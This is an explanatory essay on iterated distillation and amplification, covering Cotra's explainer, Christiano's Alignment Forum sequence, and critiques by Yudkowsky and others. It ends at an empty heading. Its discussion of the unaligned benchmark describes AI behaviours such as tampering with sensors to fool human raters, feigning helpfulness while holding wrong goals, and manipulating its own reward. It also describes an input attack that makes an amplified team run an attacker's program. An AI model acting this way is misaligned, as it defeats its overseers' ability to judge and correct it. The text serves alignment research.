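# Ajeya Cotra's "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" and the Alignment Forum sequence on iterated amplification

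## What are these texts, and what problem do they address?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed way to train AI systems that become more capable than people and still try to do what people want. A person works with many copies of an AI model and reaches better decisions than the person or the model could alone. A new model learns to reproduce those decisions quickly, the person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano, who proposed IDA, finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then researched AI alignment at OpenAI (Filan, 2021).

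Most newcomers learn about iterated amplification from two texts. One is a short explainer by Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The other is a sequence of 23 posts, including Cotra's explainer, that Paul Christiano compiled for the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety.

### The explainer and the sequence

Cotra published *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* as a guest post on Christiano's blog on 4 March 2018. Within a day, habryka (2018) linked to it on the forum LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* and asked for permission to repost it in full. The repost appeared as part of the sequence on 30 November (universal time), according to the LessWrong index page *Iterated Amplification*. Cotra calls the scheme "IDA", while Christiano mostly calls it "iterated amplification".

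Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* sequence (2018) began with a preface on 10 November 2018 and ran into February 2019. Five parts follow the preface. The first states the problem in four posts. The second uses four posts to give the intuitions behind the proposal, and Christiano thinks these intuitions may matter more than the scheme itself. The third describes the scheme in five posts, including Cotra's. The fourth has four posts on the work researchers would still have to do, and the fifth has five that break some of that work down further and suggest approaches. Christiano wrote 21 of the 23 posts. Cotra wrote one, and Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit Ought wrote the other, on splitting hard thinking into small tasks. An early announcement also listed an appendix of frequently asked questions by Alex Zhu, but the finished contents page doesn't include it.

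Much of the material predates 2018. *The Steering Problem*, the first post after the preface, abridges a document from 2014. The post on "prosaic" AI dates from 19 November 2016, and *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* from 19 October 2017. The sequence therefore collects several years of Christiano's thinking, and its vocabulary changes from post to post. Christiano says that the first four posts of the third part describe variants of one idea from different angles, and he advises readers to pick the description they find clearest and skim the others.

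In the preface, Christiano addresses people who want a somewhat detailed understanding of the proposal and something more structured than his blog. He says some knowledge of machine learning, statistics and online learning (learning from examples that arrive one at a time) will help, but that readers could also just dive in. He calls iterated amplification "a research program rather than a worked out solution", but also the most concrete framework then available for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests. Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, found Cotra's post easy but limited in scope, and the sequence quite difficult.

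### What "aligned" means here

Christiano uses the word "aligned" more narrowly than many other writers do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (first published in April 2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. He compares the system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Better knowledge would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

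Suppose A buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour, because A is aiming at "what H wants" and is merely wrong about what that is. This is the *de dicto* reading of the definition. On the *de re* reading, A would have to aim at what H actually wants, which is oranges. Christiano grants that the broader reading is defensible, but he prefers his own because the broader one includes many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. An aligned system would still have to decide sensibly when to ask H what they prefer, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be.

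Christiano describes the definition as extremely imprecise. The word "trying" is unclear, and he thinks it is a mistake to say that a machine-learning system tries to achieve whatever objective its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not try to maximise it. "What H wants" is even harder to define, and he treats making that phrase usable as part of the alignment problem.

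The word "alignment" is also disputed. Christiano earlier used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, "the control problem", but changed terms after some people objected. Control would include locking a hostile AI in a secure box, whereas alignment means preventing the AI from being hostile. One commenter complained that others were already using "alignment" in a broader sense, and that accepting the narrow one felt like accepting Christiano's view of which subproblems come first. The complaint is partly fair, since he defends the definition partly by appealing to urgency. By his interview with Filan, he was using the more specific phrase "intent alignment".

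### Why start before the AI exists

Iterated amplification is meant for what Christiano, in the 2016 post, calls "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a system that can replicate the full range of human behaviour, and a prosaic one would be built by scaling up existing learning methods, without any fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. At the time, he gave this a probability of more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level systems within 10 to 20 years.

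His case for starting early does not require this scenario to be likely. Researchers could already write code that might, with enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, produce a superhuman learner, but nobody could write code that would make such a learner pursue its owners' wishes. Waiting would not close that gap, because the scenario assumes that no new insight into intelligence is coming. Engineering details would still be missing, but he argues that knowing them would help only to a limited extent. If the right approach to alignment depends on some unknown detail, and the likeliest possibility has probability *p*, researchers can work on that possibility now. Knowing the answer in advance would then speed them up by a factor of at most 1/*p*, which is fourfold if *p* is a quarter.

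Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that nobody could align prosaic AGI and that the field first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replies that anyone who claims this is impossible has to rule out every solution people might think of, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. This is an argument against confident pessimism, but it gives no reason to expect a solution. His second reply, which better justifies the research, is that if the problem is infeasible, people urgently need to know, because then only coordination among AI developers could prevent a catastrophe.

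### Safe imitation, risky optimisation

The basic difficulty already appears in *The Steering Problem*, where Christiano asks how one could turn human-level abilities into a program as useful as a well-motivated human who has them. His example is a capable AI running an academic conference. Its owners could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too many and too varied. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than those organisers. Or they could tell it to maximise their satisfaction, but then it would optimise for whatever they measure. A thorough evaluation would make the conference much more expensive, and a superficial one would produce a conference optimised for superficial metrics. One reader later remarked that this problem starts from abilities that already exist, whereas iterated amplification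 trains a system from the ground up. That is a fair point about how the sequence fits together, but the same dilemma arises for a system trained that way.

Cotra presents the problem as a spectrum of training methods, using a personal assistant as her example. She assumes the learner could become far better at the job than any human if someone could state the objective perfectly.

Cotra places two methods at the broad end, both of which let the learner find strategies no human would have thought of. In broad reinforcement learning, the system acts in the world, people occasionally reward it according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences, and training pushes it to maximise its reward over time. In broad inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches what people do, infers their deep long-term values and acts on those. In practice, both methods optimise a proxy for what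 people care about. Cotra warns that even a proxy that is "almost" right could have an optimum that is disastrous by people's true values.

Narrow training methods stay close to human judgement. Imitation learning trains a model to act as an expert demonstrator would. Narrow inverse reinforcement learning trains it to infer only people's near-term aims, assuming their actions serve those aims reasonably well. Narrow reinforcement learning rewards it frequently, based on how reasonable each choice looks, without waiting for the outcome. These methods lower the risk of misalignment, though Cotra does not say they remove it, and they limit the model to roughly what humans can already do.

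Both texts use "overseer" for whoever supplies the training signal. One reader of Cotra's post noticed that the word covers two different jobs. An imitation learner copies the overseer, who does no overseeing in the ordinary sense. In reinforcement learning, the overseer rates the learner's actions. If nobody can write those ratings as a formula, developers can use reward learning, in which one model learns from the overseer's judgements what score to give and another system trains to maximise that score.

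The distinction between narrow and broad methods is less clear than the spectrum suggests. Another reader asked whether a system rewarded for reasonable-looking actions might engineer situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it. One suggested remedy was to reward each step by how much it improves the situation in a human's eyes. If *V*(*s*) is the human's rating of state *s*, then a step from *s*₀ to *s*₁ earns *V*(*s*₁) − *V*(*s*₀). But over a run of *T* steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving a total of *V*(*s*_T) − *V*(*s*₀). The system therefore still maximises the rating of the final state, which narrow methods were supposed to avoid. The defence was that this does little harm over short time horizons, and that a narrow overseer never has to rely on visible results to judge actions it cannot understand.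 On that account, a method is narrow when the overseer understands the actions it rewards, and frequent rewards alone do not ensure this.

Cotra then asks how people could build a system that is "both aligned and ultimately much more capable than the best humans" if they can align only systems that narrowly replicate human behaviour. IDA is supposed to answer this question.

### The unaligned benchmark

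Christiano makes the danger concrete in *An unaligned benchmark*, which he wrote a week after Cotra's post came out. He describes an AI that developers could plausibly build and that he believes would be unsafe. It has three components, which train in parallel:

- A planner in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. One network, the policy, suggests actions. Another, the value function, estimates how well things will turn out. A tree search explores many possible continuations, and the two networks learn to predict what the search finds.
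- A generative model, which learns to predict what the AI will observe after any given series of actions.
- A reward function. People look at series of actions with their predicted observations and score them, and a model learns to predict the scores. The people see the series that currently look most promising to the system.

Christiano finds it plausible that such a system would decisively outcompete humans if it used very powerful networks. It could search through long courses of action for ones that people would rate highly.

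Christiano's first worry is about what happens when the system faithfully searches for plans that human raters will score highly. As the plans grow more complicated, raters can no longer follow the reasons for individual actions and can judge only whether the predicted observations look good. Those observations show only a narrow view of the world. The planner can make them look good by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, and the second is usually much easier because far fewer constraints apply. For example, it might cooperate with an outside attacker who quietly corrupts a camera. Christiano thinks people would struggle to catch this even in an AI of human-level ability. Here the problem is harder because the system is also searching for high-scoring plans, so it uses its full power to find deceptions that raters miss.

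Christiano considers two ways the raters could score something more reliable than appearances, and he thinks neither is workable. The first is to reward plans that keep humans in control. But the raters would find it very hard to tell real control from the feeling of it, because they would have to check whether people have accurate information and whether anyone is carrying out their instructions. A system that gains from the difference will take the real control and leave people with the appearance. The second is to judge directly whether the resulting world is good, which would require the raters to evaluate an entire world in the far future, under conditions they barely understand.

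The second worry is that the networks may learn the wrong goals, since plenty of the networks that could perform well on the training examples would have them. What humans want is complicated, so a mix of rough goals that usually matches it may be easier to learn. As training demands a finer grasp of what humans want, Christiano expects a model that has somewhat wrong goals and appears helpful because doing so is useful to it. Such a model shows no sign of trouble until it encounters situations unlike its training. If many copies then fail together, people may end up in conflict with systems more capable than they are, with no way to recover.

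He adds a failure that combines the two. The learned reward function may assign very high scores to some terrible situations that never came up in training, much as image classifiers make bizarre errors on pictures altered to fool them. The AI usually needs considerable control over its surroundings to reach such situations, so the errors it can exploit tend to be ones where it has already gained influence. People can collect new ratings for the bad cases and retrain. But if the errors persist and people respond by making it harder for the AI to tamper with its observations, they may end up with an AI that can do so only by overpowering them.

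These arguments have no experiments behind them, and Christiano describes several steps as suspicion or intuition. A commenter on the 2016 post questioned one premise, arguing that reward shapes how a system thinks during training and that the finished system need not want reward at all. Christiano agreed that training need not produce a system that is trying to get reward, but he did not think this showed how to choose rewards that would lead a system to carry out human wishes. The objection does little to weaken his first worry, because the benchmark explicitly searches for plans with high predicted scores. It is compatible with his second, which is about systems that learned to want something else.

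Christiano wants a safe AI system to be competitive, meaning nearly as capable and as cheap as a benchmark, the best system that could be built without regard to safety. People could instead decline to build AI they can't control, or handicap it until they can. He takes this option seriously, and in 2016 he thought humanity would probably manage it. But anyone who quietly skimped on such an agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors might rapidly overtake everyone who kept to it. The further aligned AI falls short of the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone "to give up on aligned AI and take their chances." He therefore tries to modify the benchmark system so that it stays nearly as good but does nothing terrible, and he claims only a chance of success.

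## How does Cotra's post say the scheme works, and what must be true for it to work?

Cotra's post starts with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Like the planner in Christiano's unaligned benchmark, it chooses moves using a tree search, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves are good and who is likely to win. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano says this search takes 1,600 steps. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network would alone.

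Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's final choice directly. A better network improves the search, which gives the network a new target to learn. The cycle ends at a fixed point, where the network can no longer learn how the search will change its probabilities. Cotra calls the search an amplification of the network and the retrained network a distillation of the search.

In IDA, a person directs the amplification step, whereas in Go it is a tree search, a fixed algorithm that researchers understand well. Cotra thinks a person can do this because people already extend their abilities by delegating: a chief executive with a large team gets orders of magnitude more done in a day than one working alone. Christiano does not want to keep the tree search, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He thinks letting a system "think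 longer" might preserve it, if the system starts out close enough to wanting to be aligned. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presents the method as a way to specify behaviour too complicated for people to judge directly. People show how to break a task into simpler sub-tasks instead of supplying labelled data or a reward function.

### The personal assistant, round by round

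Cotra returns to her example of a personal assistant. The human overseer, H, trains the first model, A[0], with a narrow method such as imitation learning. Cotra assumes this method is much more powerful than anything available when she wrote. A[0] can then understand instructions in English, write emails and put together a meeting schedule roughly as H would. It has no abilities that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can use many copies at once.

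H now does the assistant's job with copies of A[0] as staff. One copy finds the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, and another balances the client's budget. Each answer is about as good as one H would have reached with more time, and H combines the answers into a decision. Cotra calls the whole team, including aids such as external memory, Amplify(H, A[0]). The team is slower and more expensive than A[0] alone, but it makes much better decisions.

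Narrow training then produces A[1], a fast model that reproduces the team's decisions. H works with copies of A[1], this stronger team trains A[2], and so on. Cotra's case for alignment follows the same steps. Each copy of A[0] acts as a human assistant would, so she hopes the team keeps H's values. If the team does, and the training is narrow enough to add no new behaviour, she hopes A[1] keeps them too.

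The example probably makes A[0] too capable. A reader of Cotra's post pointed to a discussion in which Christiano said he would probably correct the passages describing the first model as nearly human-level. As far as the reader could tell, nobody changed them in either the blog version or the repost. If A[0] is much weaker than H, each early team consists of one competent person and many poor assistants.

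Cotra also gives the loop as pseudocode:

```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

The first line defines a procedure that takes one input, the human H. The second line creates a model A with random settings, so it can't do anything useful yet. "Repeat" runs the last line over and over, and Cotra gives no rule for when to stop.

In the last line, Amplify(H, A) has H work with many calls to the current model. Distill then uses narrow, robust methods to train a new model, with that team as the overseer, on a task the team already knows how to do. The arrow assigns the new model to A, so H works with a better model on the next pass.

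Some readers thought these lines contained mistakes. One objected that a random model can't help anybody, so the first pass should be Distill(H). Another replied that the result is the same, because H can ignore useless helpers and do the task alone. The first pass therefore produces what Cotra calls A[0]. H is the same human throughout, and only the model changes, though a third reader thought H should change too because Cotra says the team takes over H's role as overseer. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* makes this explicit with the formula A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), in which H stays fixed.

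### From one person to HCH

A comment under Cotra's post shows how fast the loop could build up ability. Suppose A[0] is as much use as a rock, and each round joins one human with two copies of the current model. (This counts from the random model, one step earlier than Cotra does.) Let *a*ₙ be the number of humans whose combined work A[n] reproduces. With perfect imitation, *a*₀ = 0 and

*a*ₙ₊₁ = 1 + 2*a*ₙ, so *a*ₙ = 2ⁿ − 1.

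The first model reproduces the work of one human. The second reproduces the work of a human helped by two copies of the first, or three humans in total, and the third reproduces the work of seven. After ten rounds, the model reproduces the work of 1,023 humans, although the process never needs more than one human at a time, working with two copies of a model.

Cotra's template allows the new model either to imitate the team or to try to maximise the scores the team gives its actions. The commenter concluded that IDA is safe if the model imitates the team, because imitation is safe, but thought the score-maximising design unsafe and asked for separate names for the two.

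If the rounds never stopped, the result would be an endless tree of people consulting people. Christiano described this ideal in a 2016 post that the sequence reprints as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He considered it his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though one with plenty of problems. With HCH, we can ask whether such a tree of people would give good answers separately from whether models trained by IDA would stay close enough to it.

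The tree does nothing useful if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. One commenter proposed that Hugh answer whatever he can and split up the rest. If asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that it follows from three lemmas and send each one to a different copy. A copy that can't prove its lemma splits it again, and the copies pass their proofs back up the tree. If copies can pass questions in a loop, the definition no longer determines a single HCH. Another commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH would then have several solutions, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

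Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano defines versions that a real algorithm could run. In one, a predictor is trained to predict what a human would say after consulting that same predictor. In another, a reinforcement learner maximises the evaluation of a human who can consult the learner. Neither version can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that the reinforcement learner could probably match that algorithm's full ability and the predictor probably could not. This is a difficulty for IDA because the version he expected to be more competitive relies on the kind of training that the commenter on Cotra's post thought unsafe.

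### What Cotra says must hold

Cotra describes IDA as a template with "slots" for the Amplify and Distill procedures, neither of which anyone had fully specified. She lists three properties that seem necessary, though likely not sufficient:

- **Distillation preserves alignment.** Given an aligned overseer, narrow training can produce a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have behaved. It adds no misaligned optimisation, meaning no search for outcomes that people don't want, and it loses nothing important that the overseer values.
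- **Amplification preserves alignment.** There is some way of calling an aligned model many times that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation.
- **Some humans can reach any level of ability by delegating.** Above some threshold of general ability, a person with unlimited time and memory, and assistants of similar intelligence, can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. At least some human experts are above that threshold.

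Twelve days after Cotra's post, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the approach, later published as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) with Christiano's replies inserted. He warned that he might have misunderstood the approach. Overall, he complained that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another worse, and that he could see no single version of the scheme that answered them all. His main objections concern each of Cotra's conditions.

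### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large team of small aligned agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass along one another's phone numbers, without any of them understanding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows only English produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols.

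Searle used the story to argue that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand it even though the person can't, and that worries him. The person can't make the room order the food they like. In the same way, good people could carry out a computer program's steps without their goodness affecting what it does. Letting them depart from the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the program was working towards something good or evil.

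Christiano replied that he wasn't arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned." In his view, systems become unaligned because specific optimisation pressures push them that way. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimisation together, and that this would leave the original problem unsolved.

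A commenter accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure. Christiano answered that removing it was the goal, and he named several sources he was still struggling with: people may deliberately optimise to compete, ideas that are good at spreading may take over the team, and a person may sometimes, at random or in certain situations, start pursuing a harmful goal.

This objection weakens Cotra's reason for expecting her second condition to hold, which is that each copy acts as a human assistant would. It doesn't contradict the condition as worded, which already requires an amplification method that avoids misaligned optimisation. Christiano's reply describes what a safe method would have to achieve but doesn't supply one.

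Eric Langlois described one way the scheme could fail in a comment that won $3,000 from Christiano in a contest for the best evidence against his approach, announced in *Prize for probable problems* (2018). Langlois considered a version in which each worker sees only a small piece of the input, to keep harmful messages from corrupting anyone. Simple rules for passing pieces around can easily add up to a general-purpose computer, as programmers have often found by accident. An attacker could then write an input that makes the team run a program of the attacker's choosing without any single worker seeing anything alarming. Showing each worker less may make such an attack harder for the team to notice.

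### Can people who work for a day invent advanced mathematics?

Yudkowsky tests the third condition with agents who know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop when the day ends. He asks how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that draws on advanced calculus. He chose it because he couldn't think of an everyday metaphor that explains it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He sees how such agents could operate a program that understands calculus for them, but then the bureaucracy problem returns. The agents are limited to one day because the training method needs many examples, and developers can't collect enough if each one takes a person a month.

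Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't think this was a serious limit, because he expected even people who work in short stretches to eventually reach good enough answers. He called the disagreement empirical and suggested running the experiment. In the later discussion of HCH, a commenter asked him what a ten-level tree could achieve if each person had one day and could delegate ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if its members could pass around references to material they hadn't read. He added that most people weren't so optimistic. The commenter objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus and asked what a typical day in the tree would be like, but Christiano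 didn't answer in that thread.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano asked a sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter thought they plausibly could, since each scientist might need a day or two to absorb what the others had found and could spend the rest of the week adding to it. But the commenter thought that with ten minutes each, nobody could absorb enough, and the scientists would become "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understood. So for this commenter, whether the third condition holds depends on how long each person works, which Cotra doesn't specify when stating the condition.

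Christiano answered that the team would have to divide the knowledge as well as the work. One person could be responsible for one constraint on a theory and somebody else for another, without either holding the whole theory in mind. He also granted that some skills exist only in a trained person's brain and that nobody can extract them by asking small questions, so the team would have to relearn them from scratch. In the prize announcement, he lists reasons the approach might fail, including the possibility that important parts of thinking are both too big to learn safely from a human and impossible to split up safely.

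Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the scheme can increase ability also exposes a weakness in the Go analogy. He imagines a Go-playing network whose moves get slightly better when it runs for longer. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, then run it for 200 more. If the original network stops improving after a while, so does the procedure, because it has no outside measure of whether the network's play is getting better. AlphaGo Zero has one, since every game ends with a winner.

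Commenters on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post also pointed out that even a game of random moves has a winner, and that this result keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. Another commenter, in the prize thread, noted that the rule for deciding who has won takes in the whole board, is always correct and doesn't depend on the network. In IDA, the human judge may see only part of the situation and relies on the model for help. The commenter suggested removing these advantages from AlphaZero one at a time to see whether training becomes unstable. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore good evidence that the loop can work when there is an independent check, but much weaker evidence about tasks such as being a good assistant.

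### How exact must the imitation be?

Yudkowsky's last major objection concerns distillation, and he begins it by praising the idea of exact imitation. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Training it to solve the cube does nothing to rule out the signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid this problem, because its output would have only the properties of the human's output. Yudkowsky said that this kind of idea was why he remained excited about Christiano's thinking.

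But he expects exact imitation to be harder than superhuman performance. A Go program would need less ability to beat a historical master than to imitate his play so well that scholars couldn't tell the difference. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore probably be smarter than any human, and developers would have to make it safe before they could start on IDA.

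Whether an inexact imitation can be trusted depends on the kind of error it makes. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him except five IQ points duller. He doesn't think it's enough that people can't tell a copy from the original, because the copy might still do any harmful thing that they can't detect.

Christiano conceded most of this. He considered perfect imitation implausible and said he did not rely on it. He expected the imitations to make plenty of mistakes, but wanted a system in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment." He hoped that a smarter overseer with insight into the model's reasoning could spot hidden side effects, and that other techniques could find or rule out situations where the model would behave terribly. He thought both problems were hard, and said that a proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him he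 was doomed.

This weakens Cotra's first condition. She asks for a model that behaves as the overseer would have behaved, whereas Christiano needs only one that does no harmful optimisation. It also changes the arithmetic of the doubling example. Suppose, crudely, that each new model keeps a fraction *r* of its team's ability, so that *a*ₙ₊₁ = *r*(1 + 2*a*ₙ). If *r* is 0.9, ten rounds give the equivalent of about 400 humans, compared with 1,023 for perfect copies. If *r* is 0.4, the total never exceeds the equivalent of two humans. Amplification therefore has to add more ability each round than distillation loses.

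Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was most worried about the objections about ability and imitation. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be split up, but he was optimistic that experiments could settle the question.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. If they are right, this helps IDA most in the first round, when the model imitates a person. In later rounds, the model imitates a person working with AI helpers, so its safety also depends on whether amplification keeps that team aligned.

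Cotra says she has not explored what would have to be true for IDA training to be feasible in practice, or to compete on resources with other AI projects. She thinks it reasonable to expect a finished IDA agent to need about as many resources to run as a conventional reinforcement learner, because it is just another learned model produced by an unusual training procedure. But the training signal comes from slow teams of humans and models, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

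## What does the sequence add to the argument, and which problems does it leave unsolved?

Christiano's preface rests iterated amplification on a few key hopes:

- If an overseer is smarter than the agent in training, developers can safely use the overseer's judgement as the training objective.
- Reinforcement learning can work with very sparse feedback, so the overseer can be very expensive to run.
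- A team of aligned agents can be smarter than any of its members and still be aligned.

If all three hopes came true, training could start with a human overseer, and a team of the best agents trained so far could then always oversee the training of a slightly smarter one. The first hope is weaker than Cotra's condition on distillation, because it only requires the overseer to be able to judge what the model does. The second concerns the resources needed, which she left aside. The third largely overlaps with her conditions on amplification.

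### Training by reward

The sequence builds on these hopes in *Benign model-free RL*, a post from March 2017. "Benign" is Christiano's older word for aligned, and model-free reinforcement learning (RL) learns which actions earn reward without planning ahead in a model of the world. Christiano calls it a general outline that can use any algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness.

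The procedure starts with a human expert H, a slow, benign overseer, and uses reward learning to train an agent A on H's judgements. A runs much faster than H but is weaker, because it can do a task only if H can do it and the RL algorithm can learn it. Robust training should keep A benign on unfamiliar inputs, although A may be incompetent on them.

Repeating this step alone would produce weaker and weaker agents, so the next step is amplification. H might get an hour to think and consult A thousands of times. This team, which Christiano writes as Hᴬ, then oversees the training of A⁺, a new agent that is as fast as A and more capable.

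Cotra's template also allows training by scores, but her argument relies on narrow methods such as imitation. An imitation learner gains nothing from an answer the team would never give, whereas training by scores rewards any answer that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the team's judgement. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the system's goal. The paper treats IDA as a favourable case because developers may be able to control the optimisation and steer it away from potentially adversarial inputs. They would presumably have less control when training searches freely for high scores.

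Readers of the sequence asked why anyone would take this risk when the amplified team could demonstrate good answers. One reply was that a scheme limited to imitation could not be competitive unless reinforcement learning added nothing. Christiano suggested penalising the agent for drifting away from an attempted imitation, which he thought would be tricky but might help. His bigger concern was that developers would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. Searching over many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good algorithm, and he thinks a competitive system must be able to use it.

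Imitation also has a version of the problem. If the team searches through many options and picks one that only looks good, a model that copies the team will learn to produce the same bad option. Imitation therefore protects against exploits found during training, but not against those already in the team's work.

### Two claims about the chain of agents

Christiano first claims that every agent in this construction is benign. He argues by induction: H is benign, robust reward learning turns a benign overseer into a benign agent, and amplification turns a benign agent into a benign team. He calls this argument plausible but says nobody has formalised it.

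The induction becomes much weaker if each agent is benign only with high probability. Suppose a team calls its model ten times, the calls fail independently, and one harmful answer is enough to corrupt the team's decision. If each new model fails as often as the team that trained it, and the first model fails on 0.1% of calls, then the second fails on about 1%, the third on 9.5% and the fourth on 63%. Christiano recognises that the error probability may grow exponentially, and says amplification would then have to meet a stronger requirement. He uses the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of making a team fail less often than its members.

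Voting is the simplest way to try it. If three copies answer each call and the team takes the majority answer, a call fails only when at least two copies fail. If each copy fails with probability *p*, a call fails with probability about 3*p*², and a team that makes ten calls fails with probability about 30*p*². Starting from 0.1%, the team's failure rate drops to 0.003%, and repeated rounds reduce it further. The method helps as long as *p* is below about one in thirty. But this arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently, and copies of one model will often fail on the same input. Voting also requires answers that can be compared, and two good emails, for example, rarely match word for word.

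The second claim is that the final agent performs as well as the best that reinforcement learning can produce. It needs three assumptions:

- For every level of ability below the maximum, there is some agent below that level whose amplified team is above it.
- Starting from a better agent never gives a worse team.
- Training loses nothing that both the overseer can do and the RL algorithm can learn.

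Under these three assumptions, the agents cannot level off short of what the algorithm could learn. Suppose they did. By the first assumption, amplification could jump over that level from some starting point below it. The chain would eventually reach this starting point. By the second assumption, its team would then do at least as well, and by the third, training would keep the gain, so the agents would pass the level where they had supposedly stopped.

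Christiano warns that this oversimplifies ability. He pictures abilities as only partly ordered, since one agent may be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Chris Leong, commenting on a related post, pointed out that amplifying a worse policy may produce a better result than amplifying a better one, which the second assumption rules out. For example, a mediocre assistant that explains its reasoning could be more useful to a team than a brilliant one that doesn't.

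### What it would cost

Christiano wants the extra cost of alignment to shrink towards zero, as a fraction of the total, as AI improves. He estimates it from three quantities. The first is how much reward learning and robustness slow down training, the second is how often training calls the overseer for each call to the agent, and the third is how much more an overseer call costs than an agent call. The overhead is the first plus the product of the other two. He would be happy with

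10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%.

Here the overseer takes a thousand times as much compute to run as the agent, but training calls it only once for every 10,000 calls to the agent. If training needed the overseer once per hundred agent calls, the overhead would be 10% + 1% × 1,000 = 1,010%, and training would take about eleven times as much compute as it would without the scheme. That exceeds the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered almost certainly fatal, so the approach depends heavily on the hope that sparse feedback will be enough.

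The formula also leaves out the time needed to train a series of agents. Training *N* agents from scratch would take *N* times as long as training one, which Christiano thinks would make the scheme unworkable. Each agent could instead start from its predecessor's settings, or a single agent could be trained continuously while the overseer consults it to decide its rewards. He considers the single-agent version more practical and closer to how people already train AI.

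But a single agent can influence its own reward. Suppose the overseer asks A whether one of A's actions was good, and A's advice makes the overseer too generous. Training then strengthens whatever produced the advice, and the process can settle into a state where A manipulates the reward and the reward encourages further manipulation. The overseer could sometimes judge without A's help, or developers could use an older version of A as the adviser. Christiano notes that both remedies bring back some of the separate rounds, though perhaps with less overhead. Using a single agent also makes it harder to ensure that ability grows gradually, which matters if the overseer can only supervise an agent slightly weaker than itself.

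In 2017, Christiano put the chance that this basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". He called the scheme extremely incomplete, and his largest technical uncertainty was whether training could make agents robust enough. The estimate doesn't cover planning with a learned model, as in the unaligned benchmark, and he thought such planning was a likely obstacle.

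### Keeping a model from ever turning harmful

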